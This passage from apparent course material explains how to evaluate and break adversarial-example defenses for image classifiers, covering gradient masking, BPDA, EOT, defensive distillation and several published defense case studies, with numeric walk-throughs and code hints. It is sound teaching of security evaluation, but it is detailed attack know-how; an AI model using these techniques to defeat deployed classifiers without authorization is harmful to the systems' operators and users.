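A classifier with a single input shows how the second case arises. Suppose it rounds the input to one decimal place, multiplies by 10 and subtracts 5.5 to get the margin. An input of 0.56 rounds to 0.6, so the margin is 0.5 and the label is correct. With ε = 0.031, the attacker can lower the input to 0.529, which rounds to 0.5 and gives a margin of −0.5. But the gradient at 0.56 is zero, because a tiny change to the input doesn't change the rounded value. PGD started from 0.56 therefore never moves, and the classifier looks robust. A random start would succeed about a third of the time here, but on an image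 with 3,072 inputs, random changes mostly cancel out.

### Three kinds of useless gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. According to Carlini and colleagues, a weak form of adversarial training can leave gradients that point in an unhelpful direction around each image, so FGSM fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner divide obfuscated gradients into three types.

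Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step without a usable derivative or because the computation is numerically unstable. With ten levels, thermometer encoding writes pixel values of 0.66 and 0.69 both as 1111110000, so the derivative is zero, as in the rounding example. The original evaluation used a gradient attack designed for these codes, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 without adversarial training. BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function for the encoding in the backward pass, reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that ε and to 0% at the full value.

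Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time. Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some units in each layer to zero, with odds that depend on their size. The original evaluation used a single gradient step, which reflects only one random draw, but the model makes a new draw for the next classification. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step, a use of EOT, reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and zero at 0.031. The defense also had exploding gradients because its backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, so one defense can have more than one of these problems.

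Vanishing and exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a network many times in sequence, feeding each output into the next run. PixelDefend, for example, purifies an image before classifying it, using a generative model to replace it with a more probable one nearby. Differentiating through this process is like differentiating through a very deep network, because the backward pass multiplies by another derivative at each stage. If every stage scaled the gradient by 0.9, a thousand stages would scale it by about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. At 1.1 per stage, the result would be about 10⁴¹, too large to store in the same format. Replacing the purification step in the backward pass avoids this repeated multiplication.

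### Defensive distillation in numbers

Defensive distillation masks gradients through ordinary rounding. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that the defense reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

A network's last layer, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a number T, the temperature, before this step. The defender trains a network at T = 100, then trains a second network of the same shape, also at T = 100, on the probabilities the first one gives for the training images. The second network classifies new images at T = 1.

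If an ordinary network's logit for an image's correct label is 10 higher than for the runner-up, the runner-up's probability is about exp(−10), or 0.000045. To be equally confident at T = 100, the distilled network needs a gap of 1,000, because the gap is divided by 100 before the softmax. Training therefore inflates the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured their average size (as an ℓ1 norm) at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

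At T = 1, the softmax receives the full gap of 1,000, so the runner-up's probability is exp(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores exactly 0 for the runner-up and exactly 1 for the correct label.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong label's logit is that label's probability, and for the correct label it is the probability minus 1. Both are now exactly zero. The program multiplies them by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels, so every pixel's gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. In 32-bit arithmetic, any gap above about 104 between the top two logits rounds the runner-up's probability to zero. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic wouldn't help at a gap of 1,000, because the probability would still be smaller than the smallest positive number it can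 store, about 10⁻³²⁴.

A network whose logits are all multiplied by 100 has the same adversarial examples as before. The scaling never changes which logit is largest, so every image, altered or not, keeps its label.

An attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax, which brings the gap back to 10. The gradient is then small but not zero, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign. The attacker can also compute the loss directly on the logits, for example as the runner-up's logit minus the correct label's. The derivatives of this loss with respect to those two logits are +1 and −1 however large the gap is.

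Carlini and Wagner used the division and two smaller changes to the original attack to make the distilled MNIST network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels in each. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they used a logit loss and succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. They judged the defense to be of marginal value, which is fair for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, distillation made the attack somewhat harder, raising the average ℓ2 change they needed from 0.33 to 0.60.

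Papernot and colleagues attributed their results to gradients that were up to 10³⁰ times smaller, which they interpreted as a sign of a smoother model. But exp(−69) is about 10⁻³⁰, so increasing the logit gap by 69 would shrink the gradient that much without making any label harder to change. Their attack's success rate on MNIST fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Inflated logits would produce the same trend, so it doesn't show that the defense works.

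FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. A student who repaired only FGSM would have concluded that the defense worked. *Extending Defensive Distillation*, a 2017 follow-up that proposes an improved variant, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original and lists it among the defenses that mask gradients.

### Warning signs and their other causes

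Students can look for gradient masking without knowing how a defense works. Most of the signs are cases where a weaker attack does better than a stronger one. Students should compare the two attacks image by image, as they do when combining restarts.

If FGSM fools more images than PGD, PGD is probably stuck at a local peak of the loss that FGSM's single long step jumped over. PGD's steps may also be too few or too short, as they were in the original test of ensemble diversity. Increasing the step size and the number of steps helps separate these explanations. If PGD then overtakes FGSM, the gradients were probably usable. This comparison won't reveal the masking caused by weak adversarial training, because FGSM is the attack that fails in that case.

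Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack on the adversarially trained model. A black-box attack using images made on a different adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%. Students can make this comparison by attacking a similar undefended network and testing the resulting images on the defended model, or by using an attack that estimates gradients from the model's output scores. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label, though it takes many more queries. Even without gradient masking, a white-box attack can do worse than a black-box attack if it hasn't converged, or if the attacker ran it on a simplified copy that leaves out part of the defense.

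Accuracy that stays above zero with no limit on ε also means that the attack is failing, yet some published results show this. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defense from the 2023 edition of the conference. The reported attack success rate was only about 30% when each pixel could change by 2.5, which is effectively no limit because pixel values range from 0 to 1. A flat stretch in the curve of accuracy against ε is a milder sign of the same problem, but it can have harmless causes. The step size may have stayed fixed while ε grew. PGD can also get stuck in a flat region far from the original image, which is weak evidence of how it performs within 8/255.

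Random search should almost never find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. The 2018 paper suggests trying at least 100,000 random points within the bound for each image, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000. Trying 10,000 points on each of 100 images takes a million forward passes, about as many as 20 epochs over the CIFAR-10 training set, so the test is practical on a sample.

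Randomized defenses can cause a false alarm here. If a model mislabels an image once in 10,000 tries regardless of the noise added, testing 100,000 random points will produce about ten apparent successes. Students should classify each candidate again several times before counting it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied a strict version of this rule to stochastic activation pruning, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Their attack still reduced accuracy to below 10%.

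### Loss curves and six indicators

Comparisons between attacks reveal that something is wrong, but they seldom locate the fault. Pintor and colleagues examine the course of each attack instead. A student can start by plotting the loss at every step for about ten images that PGD failed on. The attack tries to raise this loss, and the shape of the curve suggests what went wrong:

- A line that is perfectly flat from the first step suggests zero gradients.
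- A line that jumps up and down without a trend suggests randomness or a very rough loss.
- A line that peaks and then drops may contain a success that the program discarded.
- A line still rising at the last step means the attack stopped too early.
- A line that levels off while the label is still correct means the attack is stuck.

Pintor and colleagues turn these observations into six indicators that a program can check. Two are the convergence test and the discarded-success bug from the section on PGD. A third checks whether computing the gradient returns zero or raises an error. A fourth measures the roughness of the loss by sampling 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image, and warns if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. A fifth flags images that fool a stand-in for the defense but not the defense itself. The last checks whether the attack fails even with no limit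 on ε.

Testing for zero gradients and roughness first saves time, because ten images are enough for both tests and a full attack is pointless until the student has fixed both problems. The unlimited attack comes last, for cases where nothing else explains the failure.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defenses, using 100 test images for each. The table gives each defense's accuracy under the original attack, two versions of APGD (PGD that adjusts its own step size), and an attack they repaired in response to the warnings. One version of APGD uses the cross-entropy loss and the other uses a loss based on differences between logits.

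| Defense | Warnings on the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients; unlimited attack fails | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Roughness; discarded successes; not converged; unlimited attack fails | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Roughness; discarded successes; not converged | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
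| Ensemble diversity | Not converged; unlimited attack fails | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One detector by Yu and others | Not converged; unlimited attack fails | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Images fool only the undefended network | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Not converged; unlimited attack fails | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

An attack's success can depend heavily on its loss function. Against defensive distillation, APGD leaves the model with 99% accuracy when it uses cross-entropy and 0% when it uses the logit loss. Against the detector by Yu and others, however, cross-entropy is better by 65 points. Students who have one working attack should therefore run it with both losses before investigating anything more complicated.

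A failed attack doesn't always mean masked gradients. In the ensemble diversity row, the gradients were fine and the attack only needed more steps. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two warnings, so the true accuracy may be lower than 9%.

Pintor and colleagues picked these defenses because others had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong, so the table doesn't measure how often the indicators would catch an unknown failure. They also tested for false alarms on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and got no warnings. They then ran APGD on six more recent robust models, and the unlimited attack failed on some images for every model.

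Their conclusion that all six evaluations are unreliable is too strong, since no attack of theirs lowered any of the accuracy figures. For five of the models, the unlimited attack failed on two to five of ten images, and accuracy at 8/255 was between 47% and 65%. For the sixth, by Stutz and others, it failed on all ten, and accuracy was 90%. A student choosing a model to attack would do best to start with that one.

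### The Sabre case

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) had several of these signs in its published results, and the cause was one line of code. The paper, accepted at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), proposed filtering an image and reconstructing it before classification. Carlini (2024) re-evaluated the defense in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

He began with the numbers in the paper. In one experiment, the model was 83% accurate on unchanged images and 94% accurate under attack. PGD with 100 steps did less damage than FGSM. On MNIST, Diallo and Patras reported more than 60% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can turn every image solid gray, which limits any classifier to about 10% accuracy.

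Diallo and Patras replied that accuracy rises under attack because the defense removes noise from the images. Carlini answered that, however the defense works, an attacker who returned the image unchanged would do better than the attacks in the paper. Accuracy is 83% on unchanged images and 94% under those attacks.

The bug was in the attack's gradient code, which wrapped Sabre's image transformation in BPDA even though the transformation already had a usable derivative. BPDA replaced that derivative with a crude approximation. When Carlini removed the wrapper and changed nothing else, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

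Diallo and Patras responded that their first code release had been incomplete, and they published a new version that rounds pixel values, a step their paper had not described. At ε = 8/255 the formula in the code rounds to one decimal place, and at MNIST's usual ε of 0.3 it rounds to whole numbers. A black MNIST pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 therefore returns to 0, so rounding can give some real protection on images that are almost entirely black and white. It protects much less on CIFAR-10, where many pixels lie close to a rounding boundary.

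An attacker does need BPDA to handle rounding, but this time the evaluation code left BPDA out. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and accuracy fell below the baseline's. The authors argued that they had omitted the rounding from the paper for lack of space and that it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini pointed out that if the defense fails without the rounding, the paper should have described it.

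They then said the rounding needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini asked for the details six times over six weeks and wrote to the conference's program chairs. He still had not received the details when he published his findings on May 6, 2024. New code arrived later that month with about 300 changed lines. Commenting out one line during the attack brought accuracy back to 0%.

Before designing an attack, students should read the defense's code for every place that replaces, rounds or cuts off a gradient, and ask whether each is necessary. In PyTorch, "detach" and "no_grad" cut off gradients, so they are worth searching for. Students should also record exactly which version of the code they attacked. If the authors later change the defense, the published version is still broken, and the new version needs its own test.

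### What passing the tests means

A defense can pass all of these tests and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their 2019 checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest known defenses fail at least one.

Randomness is one reason, because it defeats many gradient-free attacks as well as gradient-based ones. Both may then fail to a similar degree, so comparing black-box and white-box attacks reveals nothing. Masking can also be confined to small changes to the input. The rounding classifier at the start of this section blocks PGD at ε = 0.031 when the attack starts from the original input. With ε = 1, a random start fools it about half the time, so a few restarts bring its accuracy to zero and it passes the unlimited-ε test.

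An evaluation can also be weak without gradient masking. For instance, an attack can follow accurate gradients but optimize the wrong objective, producing an image that fools the classifier but that the defense's separate detector flags.

A warning sign shows that the attack is not working properly, but it does not prove that the defense is broken, because a better attack may or may not lower accuracy within the stated bound. A student who finds that PGD is weaker than FGSM has good reason to keep working, but has nothing to hand in until they produce altered images that the defended model mislabels.

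The results still help a student decide how to spend the remaining time. If the gradients are zero or unstable, the student should use BPDA or EOT. If the gradients look healthy and the attack has converged, more steps are unlikely to help, and the student should reconsider the attack's objective.

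## Attacking defenses that block or randomize gradients

BPDA and EOT, the standard fixes for zero and random gradients, leave PGD unchanged, so students can keep their first-stage code and change a few lines.

### Replacing a blocked derivative

Many defenses transform the image before an ordinary network classifies it. If g is the transformation and f is the network, the defended model computes f(g(x)). BPDA runs both unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the derivative of g with that of a similar smooth function. When g returns an image close to its input, as denoising and compression do, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attack then computes the gradient of f at g(x) and uses it as the gradient with respect to x. In PyTorch, students can implement this by passing x + (g(x) − x).detach() to the network. This expression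 equals g(x), but detach() excludes the bracketed term from the backward pass, so the derivative with respect to x is 1.

The rounding classifier from the previous section has a margin of 0.5 at an input of 0.56, but its gradient there is zero, so PGD doesn't change the input. The classifier multiplies the rounded value by 10, so replacing rounding with the identity function in the backward pass gives a gradient of 10, and the attacker lowers the input. With a step size of 0.008, the first step reaches 0.552, which still rounds to 0.6, and the second reaches 0.544, which rounds to 0.5 and gives a margin of −0.5. The total change is 0.016, about half of the allowed 0.031.

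The first step didn't change the margin, so a flat stretch in the loss curve is normal here. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right.

An attack that leaves the transformation out of both passes is easier to implement, but it can stop at a point that the real defense still classifies correctly. Suppose the classifier subtracts 5.8 instead of 5.5, and the input is 0.6, with a margin of 0.2. Without the rounding, the attack reaches 0.579, where the margin is −0.01, and a program that stops at its first success saves that point. The real defense rounds 0.579 back to 0.6 and labels it correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the stand-in in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and, against thermometer encoding, many times less effective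 than using it only in the backward pass.

Thermometer encoding needs a different stand-in because it turns one number into a list. For the k-th entry of a ten-level code, the paper's attack uses max(x − k/10, 0). A pixel value of 0.66 gives 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by four zeros. The derivative is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the rest. Rounding every entry up gives the real code, 1111110000. The paper's formula rounds down, so students who copied it would get all zeros.

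The same study attacked a defense by Guo and others that offered five ways to transform an ImageNet picture, and the attack on each depended on what blocked the gradient:

- Random cropping and rescaling is differentiable, so EOT was enough.
- Reducing the number of color levels and JPEG compression have no random element, so BPDA with the identity was enough.
- Total variance minimization drops random pixels and fills them in, and image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. Both are random and not differentiable, so they needed EOT and BPDA together.

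With the strongest of these transformations, the classifier kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time, within the smallest perturbation bound Guo and others considered.

### When the stand-in misleads

The identity is a poor stand-in for a transformation that moves pixels or inverts their values. If a defense shifts the picture two pixels to the right, the identity assigns each gradient entry to the wrong pixel. If it inverts the colors, replacing x with 1 − x, the true derivative is −1, so using the identity makes every step go the wrong way. Both operations have usable derivatives, so students should let the software differentiate them and use a stand-in only for any part without a usable derivative. The bug in the Sabre evaluation was wrapping a whole differentiable defense in BPDA.

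Students can test a stand-in by taking one PGD step with it on about 100 images and measuring the loss through the real defense before and after, then doing the same with a step of equal size in random directions. If the loss doesn't rise clearly more often with the stand-in, its gradient is useless. Both steps should be large enough to cross a rounding boundary, or neither will change the loss. The identity is a suspect stand-in when g(x) differs from x by many times ε. In that case, a student can train a small network to imitate g and use the network's derivative.

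BPDA sometimes succeeds only in part, as it did against Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a close match that a generative model can produce. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first built adversarial digits with that same generative model, so a perfect version of the defense would have left them unchanged. This attack failed because the real defense searches for its match by gradient descent and doesn't find it exactly. Their second attack used BPDA and succeeded on only 45% of digits. The first approach is still worth knowing for purification defenses, since searching among images that the purifier leaves unchanged avoids differentiating through it.

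### Averaging over random choices

A white-box attacker usually knows how a defense makes its random choices but not which values it will draw next. EOT therefore attacks the average. If t is one random transformation, the attack uses

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · (∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₙ(x)))

where E is the average over all transformations and t₁ to tₙ are n random draws. The program makes new draws at every PGD step.

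The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradient is. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging n draws divides the standard deviation by √n. With 100 draws it falls to 0.1 and the sign is right 84% of the time, and with 400 draws it falls to 0.05 and the sign is right 98% of the time.

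Students don't know the true gradient, but they can check their estimate by computing two independent averages of the gradient and counting the pixels whose signs agree. In this example, the two would agree on 50% of pixels with one draw each, 73% with 100 draws and 96% with 400. Agreement near 50% means the attack is following noise.

PGD also averages over the defense's random draws by itself if its steps are small. A pixel that moves the right way 54% of the time in steps of ε/4 can cross the whole allowed range in eight steps, so its position soon stops depending on earlier draws. In the long run it is on the correct side of its original value only about 62% of the time. With steps of ε/40, that rises to well over 90% after a thousand steps. This assumes that the true gradient stays the same, but it explains why running PGD for longer often helps against a randomized defense.

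Averaging takes a lot of compute. The table shows the compute needed for 100 images, measured in training passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with the same network. The last three rows are attacks from the two cases described below.

| Attack | Steps | Gradients per step | Gradients per image | Training passes for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.04 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, lab version | 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 60 |
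| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | up to 400 | up to 100 | up to 40,000 | up to 80 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 attack | 100 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000 |

At one minute per pass, the last attack would take almost three days. Students should develop the attack on 20 to 50 images with about ten draws per step, then use more compute only on the images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

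Defenders sometimes argue that attacking a randomized defense takes too much computation. Xie and others rescale each ImageNet picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and pad it with black to 331. They considered the resulting 12,528 combinations of size and position too many to attack at once. Their own attack used a small fixed set of combinations, and according to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner it overfitted to that set. Drawing new random combinations at each step of the attack avoids this overfitting without trying every combination.

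Randomness can also hurt the defender. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier built from generative models that draws random numbers for each prediction. It mislabeled the same unchanged picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the picture until the classifier got it wrong. Drawing more numbers per prediction fixes this but makes the classifier slower.

### k-Winners-Take-All

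In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced a network's usual activation function with one that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. They designed this function to make the gradient useless. They set k as a fixed share of the layer, so with a share of 0.1, a layer of 512 values keeps 51.

A layer that keeps only the larger of two values turns 3.00 and 2.99 into (3.00, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 3.01, the output jumps to (0, 3.01). The gradient at the first point describes only the first value, so it doesn't reflect the jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near ordinary images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though they changed the input by at most 0.1%.

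The original claim was 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The attacks behind it had 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.
2. They plotted the loss around clean images and found the jumps.
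3. At each new step, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 points scattered around the current image, drawn in pairs on opposite sides of it with a standard deviation of 8/255.
4. They took 100 of these steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the first model and 0.16% for the second.

The reason this worked is less clear. EOT's formula swaps the order of averaging and differentiating, which is valid only when the function has no jumps. The rounding classifier's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so averaging 20,000 of its gradients still gives zero. The finite-difference method would work, since it estimates the slope from the model's outputs alone. For example, inputs of 0.60 and 0.52 give margins of 0.5 and −0.5, a slope of 12.5.

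Tramèr and colleagues describe their plan as a finite-difference attack, but their formula averages white-box gradients. If they ran the formula, their attack ignored the jumps and still succeeded, presumably because the slopes of neighboring stretches have a common direction on average. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of black-box attacks on recent defenses, also describes the attack as gradient averaging and notes that Tramèr's team suggested a query-based attack without testing it. The team's lesson that black-box attacks can beat gradient attacks is sound in general, but this case is weak evidence for it.

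Students can repeat the case in SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a notebook that loads a k-Winners-Take-All network and attacks it at 8/255. PGD from the Foolbox library leaves accuracy at 100%. The notebook's own PGD, which keeps the best point of each run instead of the last, lowers it to 60%, so part of the apparent robustness came from the discarded-success bug. Students next look up the 2020 paper and answer questions about why the defense resists gradient-based attacks and how the 2020 attack broke it. The notebook then presents the adaptive attack, which averages over 300 samples within a radius of 0.03 and lowers accuracy to 20%.

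The notebook uses only five images, so 20% is one image. If the true robust accuracy were 50%, a random set of five would have at most one image still classified correctly after the attack about 19% of the time. Students should run at least 100 images before comparing with the published claim. The notebook also has the slow attack commented out and shows stored results, so an instructor needs to ask students to run it. SecML-Torch describes this attack as one that only queries the model, and students can check this in the code.

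Two exercises from the 2020 paper would make good follow-ups. Students could find a smooth stand-in for the activation function, so that BPDA works without the averaging. They could also make adversarial examples on a network that keeps more of its values, where the loss is smoother, and test them on the original network.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines randomness with an unusual way of adding up predictions from several classifiers. The defense resizes a CIFAR image to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the copies again, and gives all four to the network at once. It adds noise before and after the enlargement, shifts each copy by up to three pixels, and slightly changes contrast and color. Small classifiers attached to several layers each make a prediction, because an attack that makes the last layer classify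 a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers predicting "dog".

A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from that class's scores, and then takes the median or the k-th highest value for each class. In the made-up example below, the attacker has fooled layer C.

| Layer | Dog, car, ship: raw scores | After both subtractions |
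|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, −1 | 0, −3, −2 |
| B | 3, 2, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| C | 0, 20, 1 | −20, 0, −16 |
| Combined | Mean: 2.3, 7.7, 0 | Median: 0, −1, −2 |

The mean chooses "car" because one layer is extremely confident, while the median chooses "dog". The rule also damages the gradient. The winning score for "dog" is the highest score in layer A or B minus itself, so both the score and its derivative are always zero. The score for "car" depends only on layer B. A small change in the ranking makes a score depend on a different layer, which changes the gradient abruptly.

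The model's reported accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with it. Attacks on the model produced changes that people could recognize as features of the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as support for their hypothesis that a model whose attacks produce recognizable changes is also robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the official code. They measured robust accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack, consistent with the figures in the code repository. The larger models behind the higher CIFAR-10 figures were not public. Zhang and colleagues then plotted the loss and found it full of spikes. They also ran a test by Zimmermann and others that rebuilds the model's last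 layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found adversarial examples for only 60% of the images.

Their attack on the defense has four stages. In the table, the second, third and fourth PGD rows each add to the row before. All figures are averages over ten runs on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
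| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that takes the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| PGD with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| PGD with more steps, more draws and a logit loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD with the same copy and 100 draws, best settings | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Better of PGD and APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, replacing CrossMax with the mean lowered accuracy by 21 points. The attack optimizes images entirely on the altered copy, then tests them on the real defense. This contradicts the advice to keep the real forward pass, but it worked because both versions share the same layers and usually give the same answer. EOT lowered accuracy by only five points when first added, but the APGD tests showed that using many draws is crucial. Going beyond 100 draws gave no consistent gain. The order in which a student adds improvements affects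 how much each one seems to contribute.

APGD improved further when it started with a bound larger than ε. It spent 30% of its steps at 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the rest at ε. The larger bounds help it find a promising direction, but the images it returns must still be within ε of the originals.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the adversarial images in the first version of this study exceeded the 8/255 bound by up to a factor of 20. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the bound from the previous stage's output, so twenty stages could add up to 160/255. Some of the most experienced attackers in the field had made the projection error from the first assignment. Zhang and colleagues thanked Fort, corrected the code, and published the figures above.

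Fort maintains that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" against correctly bounded attacks. Its 11% accuracy fits that description, since an undefended network would score near zero, but it is far below the 62% that the same model scored under AutoAttack. He also argues that the correctly bounded attacks often match human perception, so researchers should reconsider how they measure robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes were interpretable and others weren't. Fort's argument would affect the count if people shown the altered pictures also chose the wrong label, but without that evidence, the pictures count as adversarial examples.

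### Attacks that don't use gradients

If no stand-in works, a student can treat the defended model as a black box. Some score-based attacks use the model's output scores to estimate the gradient by finite differences. Others, such as Square Attack, change random square patches and keep each change that lowers the margin. Label-only attacks, such as the Boundary Attack, start from an image that the model already mislabels and move it toward the original while the label stays wrong.

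Attacks that estimate the gradient from forward passes are slow. Measuring the slope separately for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 color values takes 3,073 forward passes, while one backward pass gives the whole gradient. Using random directions takes fewer passes but gives a poorer estimate. Repairing the gradient is usually the better choice when students can do it.

A gradient-free attack is the better first try when the defense mixes several non-differentiable steps, when it runs in software that can't compute gradients, or when the model's output jumps too often for gradients to be useful. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an ordinary network with finely rounded scores. Its gradient is zero, but finite differences over a slightly larger distance work well. Removing the rounding also works and is simpler. Label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge,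 so a student learns little from stopping one early.

Gradient-free attacks have the same problem as PGD against randomized defenses, since one lucky draw can make a bad change to the input look good. For every comparison, the student should average the model's outputs over several runs.

Transfer attacks use a similar network instead of the defended model's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues consider them weak. Two networks with the same architecture can learn very different internal features if they start training from different random weights, and the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A transfer attack therefore can't normally disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. It is a good first try when the student can make a near copy of the defended model, such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere with the mean, or the same network without its preprocessing.

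### Defenses that return misleading scores

Some recent defenses target score-based attacks on purpose. They leave the network alone and change the scores it returns, without changing the predicted label.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) begins by breaking an earlier defense of this kind, Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which makes the margin appear to rise when it is falling. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack to switch between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever progress stopped. On one ImageNet model, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% for the defense's stronger version.

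Their replacement divides the true margin into intervals of length τ and, within each interval, reports a high or low value depending on which of many thin slices the margin falls in. With their settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 10 appears as 6.6, while 9.9 appears as 10.53. An attacker who makes progress by lowering the true margin from 10 to 9.9 therefore concludes that the change was harmful and discards it.

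Attackers can tell whether they have received the high value or the low one, although the paper states that they can't, because the low values always lie in the bottom 30% of their interval and the high values in the top 70%. For 6.6, the interval starts at 6 and the remainder is 0.6. That is below hτ = 1.8, so the value is a low one, and the true margin is 6 + (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 10. For 10.53, the remainder is 4.53, so the value is a high one, and the true margin is 6 + (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 9.9. An attacker who knows τ and h can undo the defense exactly, as long as the service returns scores without much rounding. Square Attack should then do as well as on the undefended model, where it reduced a WideResNet's accuracy to 1.6%. Writing the few lines of code that undo the defense and running the attack would suit a short assignment.

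Fu and colleagues tested four versions of Square Attack and reported the worst result for each defense. On the WideResNet, their defense did worst against the simulated annealing version, which sometimes accepts a change that sets the attack back, and kept 60.9% accuracy. But the same version left the undefended WideResNet with 58.1% accuracy, so it is too weak to show that the defense works.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) describes a defense that uses the network's own gradients to choose misleading probabilities, so that an attacker who estimates the gradient gets a direction well away from the true one. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image, the defense reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%.

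Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet model. One averages ten answers for each input, as EOT would, and the other reverses direction when it gets stuck. They succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, respectively, while ordinary Square Attack under the ℓ∞ bound had succeeded on 33.8% with the same model. The adaptive attacks therefore seem to be weaker than the attack they were meant to improve. The defense always gives the same answer for the same input, so averaging ten answers wastes nine queries. Javeri and colleagues rightly argue that averaging can't remove a fixed bias, but this means that EOT was the wrong test.

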